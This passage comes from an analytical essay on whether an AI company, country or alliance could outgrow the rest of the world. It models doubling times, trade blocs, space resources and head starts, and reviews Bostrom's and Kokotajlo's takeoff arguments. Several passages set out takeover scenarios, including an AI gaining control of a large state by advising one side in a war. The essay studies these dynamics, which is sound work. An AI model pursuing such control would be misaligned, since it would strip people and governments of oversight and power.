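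A monopolist might also buy existing factories with its profits. Suppose it could charge enough for its AI to collect a fifth of world output, or about $26 trillion a year. If it spent all of this on the $400 trillion of existing capital at today's prices, it would own half in about eight years. It wouldn't need self-replicating factories, but its monopoly would have to last for years. The owners of that capital would also surely raise their prices once they saw what it was doing.

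Forethought thinks a company has one advantage over a country, because its managers can more easily agree to refuse sales that would help others copy its technology. But governments would have to leave the company alone while it built an industrial base that it could turn into military power, which seems unlikely.

### Starting bigger instead of growing faster

A company could also gain share without producing more, if its existing assets became more valuable or if it gained control of someone else's resources. Either change would in effect give it a larger starting size, so it would need fewer doublings.

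Christiano thinks a revaluation like the one in his example, from 0.01 per cent of the world's resources to 90 per cent, would matter only if it happened quickly and most people did not expect it. If investors saw it coming, they would buy chips and shares in AI companies years earlier, and ownership would be widely spread by the time prices rose. He thinks clearer communication and better decisions could make such a surprise much less likely.

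Even a huge rise in a company's value would be hard to turn into physical resources. If its shares made up 90 per cent of the world's wealth, it couldn't exchange them all for factories, because all other assets would make up only 10 per cent. The price of its AI would also fall if it ran enough copies to make skilled thinking plentiful. It could keep the price high by limiting supply, but it would give up some of the output that made its AI valuable.

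A smaller revaluation is easier to believe and would still save a lot of time. If a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources became worth a hundred times as much relative to everything else, it would have about 1 per cent and need 6.6 doublings instead of 13.3. Forethought's monopoly scenario partly relies on such a revaluation, because AI chips are a small part of the world's capital today but would become the source of nearly all its best thinking.

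Kokotajlo thinks an AI might gain control of a large state by advising one side in a war. That would save even more time. In the table, control of a state changes only the project's starting size. The project's resources are assumed to double every year and everyone else's to grow 3 per cent a year.

| Starting position | Share | Doublings to parity | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | 0.01% | 13.3 | 13.9 |
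| The same company after a hundredfold revaluation | 1% | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Control of a fifth of American output | 5.1% | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Control of all American output | 25.5% | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Control of the state would therefore save the company about twelve years, more than it could save by doubling its own speed. But the table leaves out the hardest part, getting and keeping control. Influence over a president or a ruling party doesn't give the company command of the economy, and officials can refuse orders. A conflict over who was in charge might also destroy much of what the company hoped to gain.

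The American government could also take control of the company. Anthropic's revenue run rate is 0.06 per cent of world output, so taking it over would add almost nothing to the American share. But Anthropic's AI could be worth far more to the government than its revenue if the AI made the rest of the American economy double faster.

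## Could a country or an alliance outgrow the rest?

A country with a quarter of world output needs only 1.6 more doublings than the rest of the world to match the rest's combined output, but its share stays the same while all economies grow at the same exponential rate. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay, thinks growth would become superexponential after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any work people can do). Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones, and a country or alliance with a modest majority of world output could end up with almost all of it.

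### Why size would start to matter

With AGI and capable robots, an economy could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. This loop alone would make the economy double at a steady rate, because twice as many robot factories of the same design make twice as many robots in the same time. Growth speeds up if a larger economy also does more research and gets more practice at making things, and so finds better designs sooner.

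In Forethought's simplest version, countries neither trade nor copy one another, and the output of each follows the same equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant, the same for everyone. Output has doubled once the denominator falls to a half, so the first doubling takes 1/(2kY₀). A country half the size takes twice as long. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, because a country that has doubled is in the same position as one that started twice as large.

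Suppose one bloc starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, and the larger bloc's first doubling takes a year. By then the larger bloc has 120 units and the smaller has 60, so the larger bloc's share has risen from 60 to 67 per cent. Six months later the figures are 240 and 80, and its share is 75 per cent. It reaches 99 per cent just before the end of the second year.

The growth this takes follows from turning the equation upside down:

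1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt

The reciprocal of every country's output falls at the same speed, so the difference between two reciprocals never changes. For blocs that start with 60 and 40 units, it stays at 1/40 − 1/60, or 1/120. When the larger bloc has 99 per cent of their combined output, its output L is 99 times the smaller bloc's, so the difference is 99/L − 1/L, or 98/L. Setting this equal to 1/120 gives L = 11,760, which is 196 times its starting output.

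The same steps work for any majority. The last column shows how much the smaller bloc has grown by the time the larger one has 99 per cent.

| Larger bloc's starting share | Growth it needs for 90% | Growth it needs for 99% | Smaller bloc's growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 196-fold | 2,401-fold | 25-fold |
| 55% | 36-fold | 441-fold | 5.4-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold | 196-fold | 3-fold |
| 73% | 4.8-fold | 59-fold | 1.6-fold |

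### How much room does the argument need?

A narrow majority therefore helps only if the economy can grow enormously before it reaches physical limits. The 60 per cent bloc reaches 99 per cent of world output when that output is about 120 times today's level, and the 51 per cent bloc when it is about 1,240 times. Davidson and Hadshar's figure of 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth is roughly 500 times the world's current energy use. At today's energy use per unit of output, that is more than enough for the 60 per cent bloc to reach 99 per cent, but not enough for the 51 per cent bloc.

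Growth also has to become extremely fast. If the 60 per cent bloc's first doubling takes a year, its last one before it reaches a 99 per cent share takes less than four days. If doubling times stop falling before then, both blocs end up growing at the same rate and their shares stop changing again, with the larger bloc ahead by a fixed length of time. For the 60 per cent bloc, that lead is one year, because the smaller bloc needs a year to grow from 40 units to the 60 that the larger one started with. A one-year lead gives the larger bloc a 99 per cent share only if output can double 6.6 times in a year, or about every eight weeks. The 51 per cent bloc is only 30 days ahead, so output would have to double every four and a half days.

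Forethought gives a much milder requirement, that output double every couple of years. In its example, a country with 50 per cent more output than another is 14 years ahead at today's 3 per cent growth. If it is still 14 years ahead when both economies double every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. This holds if each country's growth speeds up only when its own output reaches a certain level. If AI speeds up both countries at the same time, the lead immediately shrinks to 14 months, because that is how long an economy doubling every two years takes to grow by 50 per cent.

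The equation also assumes that a country's growth rate doubles every time its output doubles, which is the fast end of the range that Davidson and Hadshar gave for robots. Their figure for the economy as a whole was three doublings of output for each doubling of the growth rate. With that figure, the 60 per cent bloc would have to grow about 16,000-fold to reach 99 per cent, instead of 196-fold, and the 51 per cent bloc about 20 million-fold. A bloc with a majority would still pull ahead, but one with a narrow majority would probably reach the limits to growth long before it dominated.

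### Trade makes the bloc the unit

Countries trade, and Forethought accepts that this changes who can win. Two countries that trade extensively behave more like one large economy, so the faster growth goes to larger trading blocs rather than larger countries. If the rest of the world, with 75 per cent of the economy, traded among itself without the United States, it would outgrow the United States. By the equation, the American share of the world economy would fall to 17 per cent when the others had doubled their output, and to less than 5 per cent when they had grown tenfold.

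An actor therefore needs more than half of world output before this kind of growth gives it an advantage over the rest. The threshold would be lower if the others stopped trading with each other. Trade barriers between China, Europe and India would thus help the United States, which is larger than any other single economy, in the same way as extra growth at home.

If the whole world trades freely, everyone grows at the same rate, and shares of the world economy again stay fixed. A bloc with most of the world economy can outgrow the rest only by trading less with them or by insisting on terms that keep them behind. Either choice also slows its own growth. If a fully open world economy would double in a year, a separate bloc with 60 per cent of it would take 20 months to double, and the excluded 40 per cent would take 30.

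A country or alliance with more than half of world output would be in a strong position to negotiate, because it would outgrow the rest even without a deal, but a country with a quarter would not. Forethought doubts that the United States could raise its share above half by bargaining with other countries one at a time, because its share would shrink towards zero if the talks failed. Splitting the gains so that everybody's share stays the same is also an obvious deal that seems fair. The United States has traded with other countries for the past hundred years without reaching a majority of world output.

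### No country can make everything

Treating output as a single number hides how much countries depend on one another. Making advanced chips, for example, takes many steps in different countries and requires lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. A country that cut off all trade would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of these machines.

Forethought thinks a country or alliance with most of the world's output could withstand this loss. In its example, the United States produces more than half of world output and stops trading, and output everywhere falls to a third of its former level. The United States would still produce more than half. It might instead threaten to stop trading to get a deal that spares everyone the loss but still lets it outgrow the others. It might also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grows more slowly but never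 falls, which Forethought considers especially plausible. If the economy doubles every week, losing trade may set growth back by only a few weeks.

This reply depends on everyone losing about the same proportion. If American output fell from 60 units to 20 while the rest of the world's fell from 40 to only 20, the United States would no longer produce most of the world's output. The reply also depends on when the break comes. An economy that keeps doubling every year needs 1.6 years to recover from a threefold fall. But on Forethought's own equation an economy grows more slowly after it shrinks, so one whose next doubling would have taken a year needs four years to recover. Recovery becomes quick only once growth is very fast, and until then the leader has to keep trading with the countries it hopes to outgrow.

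### Who would be excluded next?

Forethought also considers whether a majority would fear setting a precedent. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on, until only two people were left after seven rounds. Anyone who saw this coming might prefer a rule that nobody is ever excluded, even if they would be in the first majority.

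Forethought has four replies. First, some people take such risks anyway, as coup plotters do when they break the law that would later protect them. Second, a shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, if no smaller group within it could unite around anything as motivating. Third, members might use AI to make binding promises never to split. Fourth, if the majority is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. Forethought finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing.

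Limits to growth also weaken the objection. The 51 people would have to grow 2,401-fold to reach 99 per cent, and the 26 would then have to grow another 2,450-fold. The Earth may not have room for this combined growth of almost six million-fold. The members of a narrow first majority might reasonably expect growth to end before some of them could outgrow the others, although a later split that left out only a small minority would need much less growth.

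The reply about government also has a weakness, because the government would need to keep its power over people who were becoming enormously rich. If a few companies owned most of the robots, they might be able to choose their own partners.

### Could the United States pass half?

Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise the United States' share of world output from a quarter to more than half. Its precedent is Britain, whose share it puts at 1 per cent in 1500 and 8 per cent in 1900. Forethought applies this eightfold rise to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, because multiplying a 25 per cent share by eight would give an impossible 200 per cent. The United States now produces 1 unit for every 3 produced elsewhere. Multiplying that ratio by eight gives 8 to 3, which is a share of 8/11, or about 73 per cent. Britain's share in 1500 was so small that multiplying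 either the share or the ratio by eight gives nearly the same answer.

Britain's share of world output did rise eightfold, but the industrial revolution accounts for only part of that. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that the share was 1.1 per cent in 1500 and 2.9 per cent in 1700, before the industrial revolution began. It reached about 9.0 per cent in 1870 and was 8.2 per cent in 1913. The table shows what the same rise in the odds would do to the United States' share, depending on the year the British comparison starts.

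| Period | British share of world output | Rise in the odds | American share after the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1870 | 1.1% to 9.0% | 8.9-fold | 75% |
| 1600 to 1870 | 1.8% to 9.0% | 5.4-fold | 64% |
| 1700 to 1870 | 2.9% to 9.0% | 3.3-fold | 52% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 5.2% to 9.0% | 1.8-fold | 38% |

Based on growth from 1700 to 1870, the period that best fits the industrial revolution, the United States' share would rise to only just over half. A bloc with 52 per cent would have to grow almost 1,200-fold to reach 99 per cent, compared with 59-fold for one with 73 per cent. The precedent therefore suggests that a technological leader can greatly increase its share, but not that it would get a comfortable majority.

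Britain also started very small. It could buy cotton and grain from a world economy many times its size, and sell cloth to it, without running short of suppliers or customers. If a country already has a quarter of the world economy, the economy left for it to trade with is only three times its size.

While the United States produces less than half of world output, its size is a disadvantage. On Forethought's equation, a united rest of the world with three times American output grows three times as fast. For the American share to rise, a lead in AI would have to more than triple America's k, the growth rate per unit of output. That might happen if the others had no AI close to the frontier, and Forethought thinks an American majority is more plausible in that case. It is much less likely if everyone can buy good AI at about the same time.

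### China's route through industry

Forethought applies the same precedent to China, whose smaller share it estimates at about a fifth of world output, or 1 unit for every 4 produced elsewhere. An eightfold rise in that ratio would give China two-thirds of world output. Forethought considers this more likely if superintelligence turns out to require a massive industrial build-up.

The IMF forecasts that China will produce about 17 per cent of the world's output in 2026, so it needs 2.3 doublings to match everyone else combined. But China already accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing. If manufacturing share is what matters when robots start to build robots, it needs only 1.2 doublings. Denain and Rivière estimate that China can also build robot factories much faster than most Western countries.

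Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discussed the kind of advantage China has in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*. They considered why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a regime could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. In a March episode, the economist Phil Trammell discussed whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI.

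A country that can hold down consumption might have an advantage. In Binder's model, an automated economy with factories running day and night doubles every 1.2 years if it reinvests everything, but every 2.2 years if it consumes roughly half its output. If China reinvested everything while everyone else consumed half, China would pass the United States in about a year and a half and match the rest of the world combined in about six. These figures assume that all these economies are already fully automated. Democracies might also respond by consuming less. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder discusses why competition makes it hard for a country to keep choosing slow growth.

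Davidson and MacAskill also discussed why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output, so if technology advanced in step with output, a country twice as large would be 30 years ahead. The United States already has about 1.5 times China's output, so it would need only another 0.4 doublings to reach twice China's output, far less than it needs to match the whole world.

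But total output is a poor measure of technology. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, or three doublings, but British technology is not 90 years behind. Most of the gap comes from population, and the two countries use much the same inventions. Having twice a rival's GDP would mean a 30-year lead only if the extra output came from better technology that the rival lacked.

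### An alliance that already has half

An alliance might have a majority of world output even before AI speeds up its growth. Forethought estimates that the United States has about 25 per cent of world output, the European Union 15, Japan 4, the United Kingdom 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5, which adds up to 50.5 per cent. These countries could in principle form a trading bloc and outgrow everyone else, and Forethought considers this the most likely way for a leader to outgrow the world. The United States and some of its allies already restrict exports of AI chips to China, and they could extend the restrictions to AGI.

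The bloc's majority is very thin, and it would disappear if Canada stayed out. By Forethought's equation, a bloc with 50.5 per cent of world output would have to grow 4,851-fold to reach 99 per cent against a united opposition, and almost 400-fold to reach 90 per cent. Adding South Korea and Taiwan, which together produce about 2 per cent of world output, would reduce the growth needed for 99 per cent to roughly 900-fold.

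The alliance's majority of world output also depends on using market exchange rates. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy is already larger than the American one, and the alliance has well under half of the total. Market rates are a better guide to what a country can buy abroad, but price-adjusted figures are probably closer to what it can build at home, which matters more to a bloc that has cut itself off.

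The alliance's best hope is therefore to combine its size with better AI. If its members had AGI and the excluded countries did not, the alliance's share could rise well above half before it had to rely on size. The excluded countries might also fail to unite, since they include rivals such as India and China. Each would then grow at a speed set by its own much smaller economy.

The worry about precedent is most serious here. The United States would account for almost exactly half of the alliance, so it would need only one or two partners to outgrow the remaining members later. Before giving up trade with China, smaller allies might ask for guarantees, such as control over part of the chip supply chain or a say in how the AI is used. A shared commitment to democracy might reassure them, but it could also turn voters against the plan. Forethought expects many Americans to dislike a policy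 that makes the whole world, including the United States, poorer in order to dominate it.

Forethought concludes that the leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Forethought is unsure whether anyone would make that effort.

### Resources that nobody owns yet

A country could also raise its share by claiming resources that don't yet belong to anyone. Forethought mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest such resource by far is sunlight in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If raw materials didn't run short, using all the Sun's energy could increase output about a billionfold, or 30 doublings.

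Whether this would create dominance depends on how countries divided the resources. Suppose space offered a hundred times as much as the world produces today. A country with 25 per cent of world output would keep the same share if it got 25 per cent of the new resources, but would end up with about 98 per cent of the total if it got 99 per cent of them. Forethought doesn't settle which is more likely. Other countries might resist if they expected to lose everything, although the leader might be able to credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

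Even dividing the solar system's resources in proportion to output could make an existing lead permanent. Suppose better technology has given the United States 90 per cent of world output. Other countries will eventually catch up, once US technology reaches its limits. But if the United States has taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources by then, it will keep about 90 per cent of output.

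A lead in launching rockets might make the division very unequal. In November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack, formerly a researcher at Forethought, discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying (Forethought's *ForeWord*). They also asked whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. The first country there could take scarce orbital slots, get more practice, and build from material already in space. But a large share of launch capacity would not by itself give a country the same share of the Sun's energy, and other countries could build large rockets of their own before anyone had much industry in space.

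*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, gives more reasons why a small head start might be decisive, based on a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Capturing 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output would provide more than a million times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Collectors could power machines that mine asteroids to make more collectors, so the swarm would grow slowly at first and then very quickly. In a 31-year plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, machines mine 99 per cent of the material in the last four years.

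By the post's estimates, a project that invested $500 million would have about 80 times its original collector area after four years of this growth. A rival who started then would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. The leader might also place its collectors closer to the Sun, where they would block sunlight from its rivals' collectors. A small country that was losing on Earth could therefore overtake a richer one by investing in space early.

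These estimates are weak evidence. The post's timetable, in which construction starts between 2035 and 2060 and takes 20 to 60 years, is partly based on an unpublished model. In its main example, the first mover ends up with about five times as much energy as the second, which is 83 per cent of their combined total rather than 99. To gain complete control, it would need to use that lead to block its rival. One commenter pointed out that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and that radiation and the difficulty of sending power over such distances don't suggest lasting dominance by a single actor.

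Another commenter argued that anyone who could build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, so every capable country would already be racing to grow. In the commenter's view, a year's delay would be decisive, so nobody would choose to wait. The commenter also calculated that a million-tonne colony that doubled in size every month could process a mass equal to the planet Mercury's in about four years. The calculation ignored problems such as getting rid of heat.

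The first large industry in orbit may be much more modest, such as the data centres discussed in Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*. These would use the stronger and nearly constant sunlight in orbit, but they depend on Starship bringing launch costs down towards $100 a kilogram or less.

In a comment on the EA Forum post, Davidson guessed that growth on Earth could produce a decisive strategic advantage before anyone needed to go to space, because there is so much room left for it. That is more likely for an actor that starts with a large majority. By Forethought's equation, at today's energy use, a bloc with 60 per cent could reach 99 per cent using about 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, while the alliance with 50.5 per cent would need about a quarter of it.

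## How long a head start would the leader need?

The value of a head start depends on how many times the leader's resources double during it. A year's lead is worth little if they double every three years, but it would be very hard to overcome if they double every month.

### Converting time into size

Suppose two projects start at the same size and grow in the same way, but one begins earlier. If L is the head start and T is the doubling time, the leader is always L/T doublings ahead. Its size compared with its rival's is therefore:

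ratio = 2^(L/T)

A six-month head start makes the leader 1.4 times as large as its rival if resources double every year, and 64 times as large if they double every month.

| Head start | Doubling every 3 years | Every year | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.02 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |
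| 3 years | 2 times | 8 times | 512 times | 69 billion times |

The last figure is only theoretical because it requires 36 doublings, and Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the available sunlight limits robots to about 30.

Once both projects are growing at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. To be a hundred times as large as its rival, which is the gap in RAND's economic model, the leader needs a head start of 6.6 doubling times. If the projects double in size every year, that is more than six and a half years.

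A head start can make up for a smaller starting size. The American economy is about 1.5 times as large as China's, a lead of 0.6 doublings. If both economies doubled every year once they had the technology, China could cancel the American advantage by starting seven months earlier. If both doubled every month, a head start of 18 days would be enough.

The same head start becomes more valuable if growth speeds up. In the earlier example, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. A leader with a six-month head start is then 1.4 times as large as its rival after one year, 3.5 times after four years and about 260 times after 4.9 years, though the rival is still six months behind. But if doubling times never fell below three months, the leader would never be more than four times as large.

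A project could also lose its lead in AI before its factories open. Based on Denain and Rivière's estimates of construction times, a Western project might have to start at least 15 months before a Chinese rival just to open its first new robot factory at the same time, unless it could convert existing car plants.

### Leading one rival or everyone

A project can be far ahead of the second-placed project and still be smaller than everyone else combined. If a company with Anthropic's share of world output, about 0.06 per cent, grew 64-fold before a rival of the same size started growing, it would have about 4 per cent of the total. It would be 64 times as large as the rival but still much smaller than the American economy.

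How long a head start the leader needs depends on who else gets the technology. If only one equal rival ever does, and both eventually outgrow everyone else, a 64-fold lead gives the leader more than 98 per cent of the total. If ten equal rivals all get it at the same time, the same lead gives the leader 86 per cent. If output doubles yearly, a six-month head start is a lead of only 1.4 times, which would give the leader 59 per cent against one rival but 12 per cent against ten.

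If the whole world gets the technology, the leader's share stops rising once the others grow as fast as it does. The leader therefore has to finish all its doublings before the others start growing that fast. A company needs about 11 doublings, and a country with a quarter of world output needs 1.6. The table assumes that nobody else grows during the head start.

| Doubling time | Head start the company needs for parity | Head start the country needs for parity | Company's final share after a one-year head start | Country's final share after a one-year head start |
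|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 32 years | 4.8 years | 0.08% | 30% |
| 1 year | 10.6 years | 1.6 years | 0.13% | 40% |
| 4 months | 3.5 years | 6 months | 0.5% | 73% |
| 1 month | 11 months | 7 weeks | 72% | 99.9% |

A one-year head start would therefore be enough for the country if its resources doubled every four months, but the company's would need to double roughly every month. Rivals would probably start one after another, so the leader might keep gaining on the slowest of them for longer than the table allows.

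### Bostrom's comparison with past races

Bostrom compares the usual time gap between rival projects with the length of an AI "takeoff", the time a system needs to go from human level to strong superintelligence. He gives the approximate gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union for six technologies that both considered strategically important.

| Technology | Gap between the first and second country |
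|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Launching a satellite | 4 months |
| Launching a person into space | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, these gaps suggest that the first project would almost certainly finish before any other began. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible if takeoff is of intermediate length.

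Even if two takeoffs overlap, one project could end up dominant. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. Each project needs nine months to reach the crossover, after which its AI improves mainly through its own work, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens when the first one passes the top and speeds up down the other side.

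The example depends on the fast phase being shorter than the lead. If the leader were only one month ahead, its rival would be two months into the three-month fast phase when the leader finished. The leader would have at most a month to use its advantage.

A lead as long as the gaps in Bostrom's list would often be enough for a large country. At yearly doubling, a country with a quarter of world output would need 19 months to reach parity, and three of the six gaps were longer than that. The company would need more than ten years, over twice the longest gap. If resources doubled every four months, the company would need about 42 months, and two of the gaps were at least that long.

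But six races between two superpowers are thin evidence about AI companies. Each gap also measures the delay before a rival had one particular machine, not the delay before its whole economy could grow as fast as the leader's. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that Bostrom's examples suggest an AI project about as large and complex as a nuclear or rocket programme, which Hanson thinks is far too small to produce a broadly capable system.

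Bostrom also thinks there is a limit to how short the usual gap can become. Some projects will have better staff or better luck, and a rival might need many months to switch to a superior approach even if it could watch the leader closely. One of Grace's readers doubted this, since a government with access to the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the government might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might not suit its computers.

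### Thirty years of progress in three

A technological lead might be decisive even if the leader's economy is no larger than its rivals'. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI. For the sake of argument, he accepts a forecast he attributes to Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He then puts the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

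His argument starts with military history. He claims that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the whole world of 1910.

One reader objected that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. Kokotajlo first replied that Germany could have captured western Europe's industry and adapted within a year or two, but later accepted that the reader might be right. The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States invaded with roughly a 30-year lead in weapons and still suffered a political defeat.

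If a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, three years should be enough when change runs ten times faster, and about four months when it runs a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo thinks leads of this length are fairly common in technology today.

Like the head-start formula, this reasoning measures the lead against the pace of change. At the recent pace of economic growth, a 30-year lead amounted to roughly one doubling of output. If growth were ten times faster, a three-year lead would amount to the same. One doubling would raise a country's share of world output from 25 per cent to only 40 per cent, so Kokotajlo's argument relies on better weapons to make up the difference.

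"The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a similar case from the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in troops or tanks, but its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

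His figures are consistent with one another only if military technology speeds up enormously. He imagines a century of progress in less than a decade, so a two-year lead would equal at least 20 years of progress at the normal rate. For a three-month lead to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 80 times faster than normal. The Gulf War is also a poor test of world domination, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition did not try to govern it.

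Chan and colleagues similarly think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. But the tenfold acceleration they consider possible applies to AI, and they caution that experiments and supply chains could keep progress in other technologies much slower. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question whether the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers.

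### How a smaller innovator could stay ahead

An obvious objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that no single project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He replies that it wouldn't have to, because every project can use public ideas, while a private discovery can be used only by the project that made it, unless somebody else finds it independently.

Suppose there are 900 public ideas, and the leader has 100 private ones while the second project has 50. The leader can use 1,000 ideas, more than anyone else, even if the rest of the world discovered all 900 public ones. If having more ideas makes it easier to find new ones, the leader's advantage will grow.

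The leader would have to keep its discoveries secret long enough to outgrow the world. Kokotajlo doesn't expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times more common just because research gets faster, since the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years to catch up. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI company might have to guard only one project for a few years.

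A secretive project also needs money. Kokotajlo notes that DeepMind could operate for years without a profit because its parent company covered its losses. He thinks investors or governments could support a leading project in the same way for about five years. He would count a coalition of rivals that shared their research as another project, which might gain the decisive advantage instead.

In Kokotajlo's main scenario, the leader starts with a one-year lead, but leaks and sales reduce it to six months. He says this would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. That looks like a slip, because multiplying six months by 10 to 100 gives 5 to 50 years. By his standard of 30 years, the lead would be enough only if change were at least 60 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution.

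Another reader pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from large countries, while a billion-dollar project would spend most of its path to dominance growing to that size. Kokotajlo agreed that smaller actors need longer leads. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably take over the world of 1920, but was less sure about the world of 1970. If a small actor needs a 100-year lead, that would shrink to one to ten years in the faster future he describes.

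### A lead in ideas can grow while the lead in time shrinks

In 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead. A lead in ideas is the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and its rival doesn't. A lead in time is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's present position:

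lead in time = lead in ideas / ideas the rival gains each year

If every project keeps all its ideas private, the lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

Real projects, however, get many of their ideas from outside. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas are public, most of what speeds up the leader speeds up the second project equally. The gap between them might grow slightly, but the second project would need much less time to cover it because it would also be progressing faster.

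Suppose, for example, that the leader is 300 ideas ahead and its rival gains 100 a year, so its lead is three years. Progress then speeds up until the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year. Meanwhile, 4,500 new ideas become public, the leader finds 500 of its own and the rival finds 400. The leader is now 400 ideas ahead, but its lead in time has shrunk from three years to less than five months.

If progress sped up tenfold, the leader would have to be 3,000 ideas ahead to keep its three-year lead. At the original pace, that would have been a 30-year lead. Kokotajlo therefore concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a speedup is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one was in the twentieth century.

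A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo thought it might, and admitted that his model was "a bit janky" on this point. But measuring in ideas still doesn't support the original argument. If domination takes 3,000 ideas, the leader in the example is far short with 400, however fast everyone is progressing.

The correction applies equally to forecasts about countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the assumption that a temporary speed advantage becomes a permanent strategic position. It notes that the best American model's measured lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent in about a year.

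### What Kokotajlo kept

Kokotajlo still thought a 30-year lead would have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage during the industrial era, and that an AI project could plausibly start with a lead of a few months to a few years. He gave up the claim that the project had a reasonable chance of keeping that lead, but he did not conclude that a decisive strategic advantage was impossible. He now saw an automatic force against dominance that is stronger when progress is spread across more projects.

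That force would be weak if one company did much of the work itself. Kokotajlo thinks a company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He is guessing, not reporting a result of his model, but the earlier example shows why the share matters. If the leader found 1,500 of the new ideas instead of 500, and only 3,500 became public, it would finish 1,400 ideas ahead. At the same final pace, its lead would be about 17 months instead of five. It would still have less than half of the 3,000-idea lead it would need to be three years ahead.

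Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, which makes a share of 30 per cent easier to imagine. But several companies have large data centres, and if they all automated their research at about the same time, the leader's share might not rise at all.

The leader might also be far ahead in only one field. One commenter on the review distinguished a broad advantage across many abilities from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in a single important ability. Projects start with different strengths, and progress in a new field tends to be fastest at first, while easy discoveries remain. Different projects might therefore lead in different fields, and each might briefly have a chance to dominate but not be sure enough to take it.

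Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo about large countries. He thought a major power could plausibly build up a technological lead and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less time as progress sped up. But he rejected the argument for companies, because a project would already need a large fraction of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else combined.

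Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could gain control of it through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery", helped by advanced technology. The company would then need only as long a head start as a country would, which is much shorter, but it would have to gain control before rival states caught up.

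## Would copying and trade let others keep up?

Kokotajlo worried that leaks shorten a leader's head start. Copying can also keep the leader from pulling ahead at all, because any discovery others can use raises their growth too.

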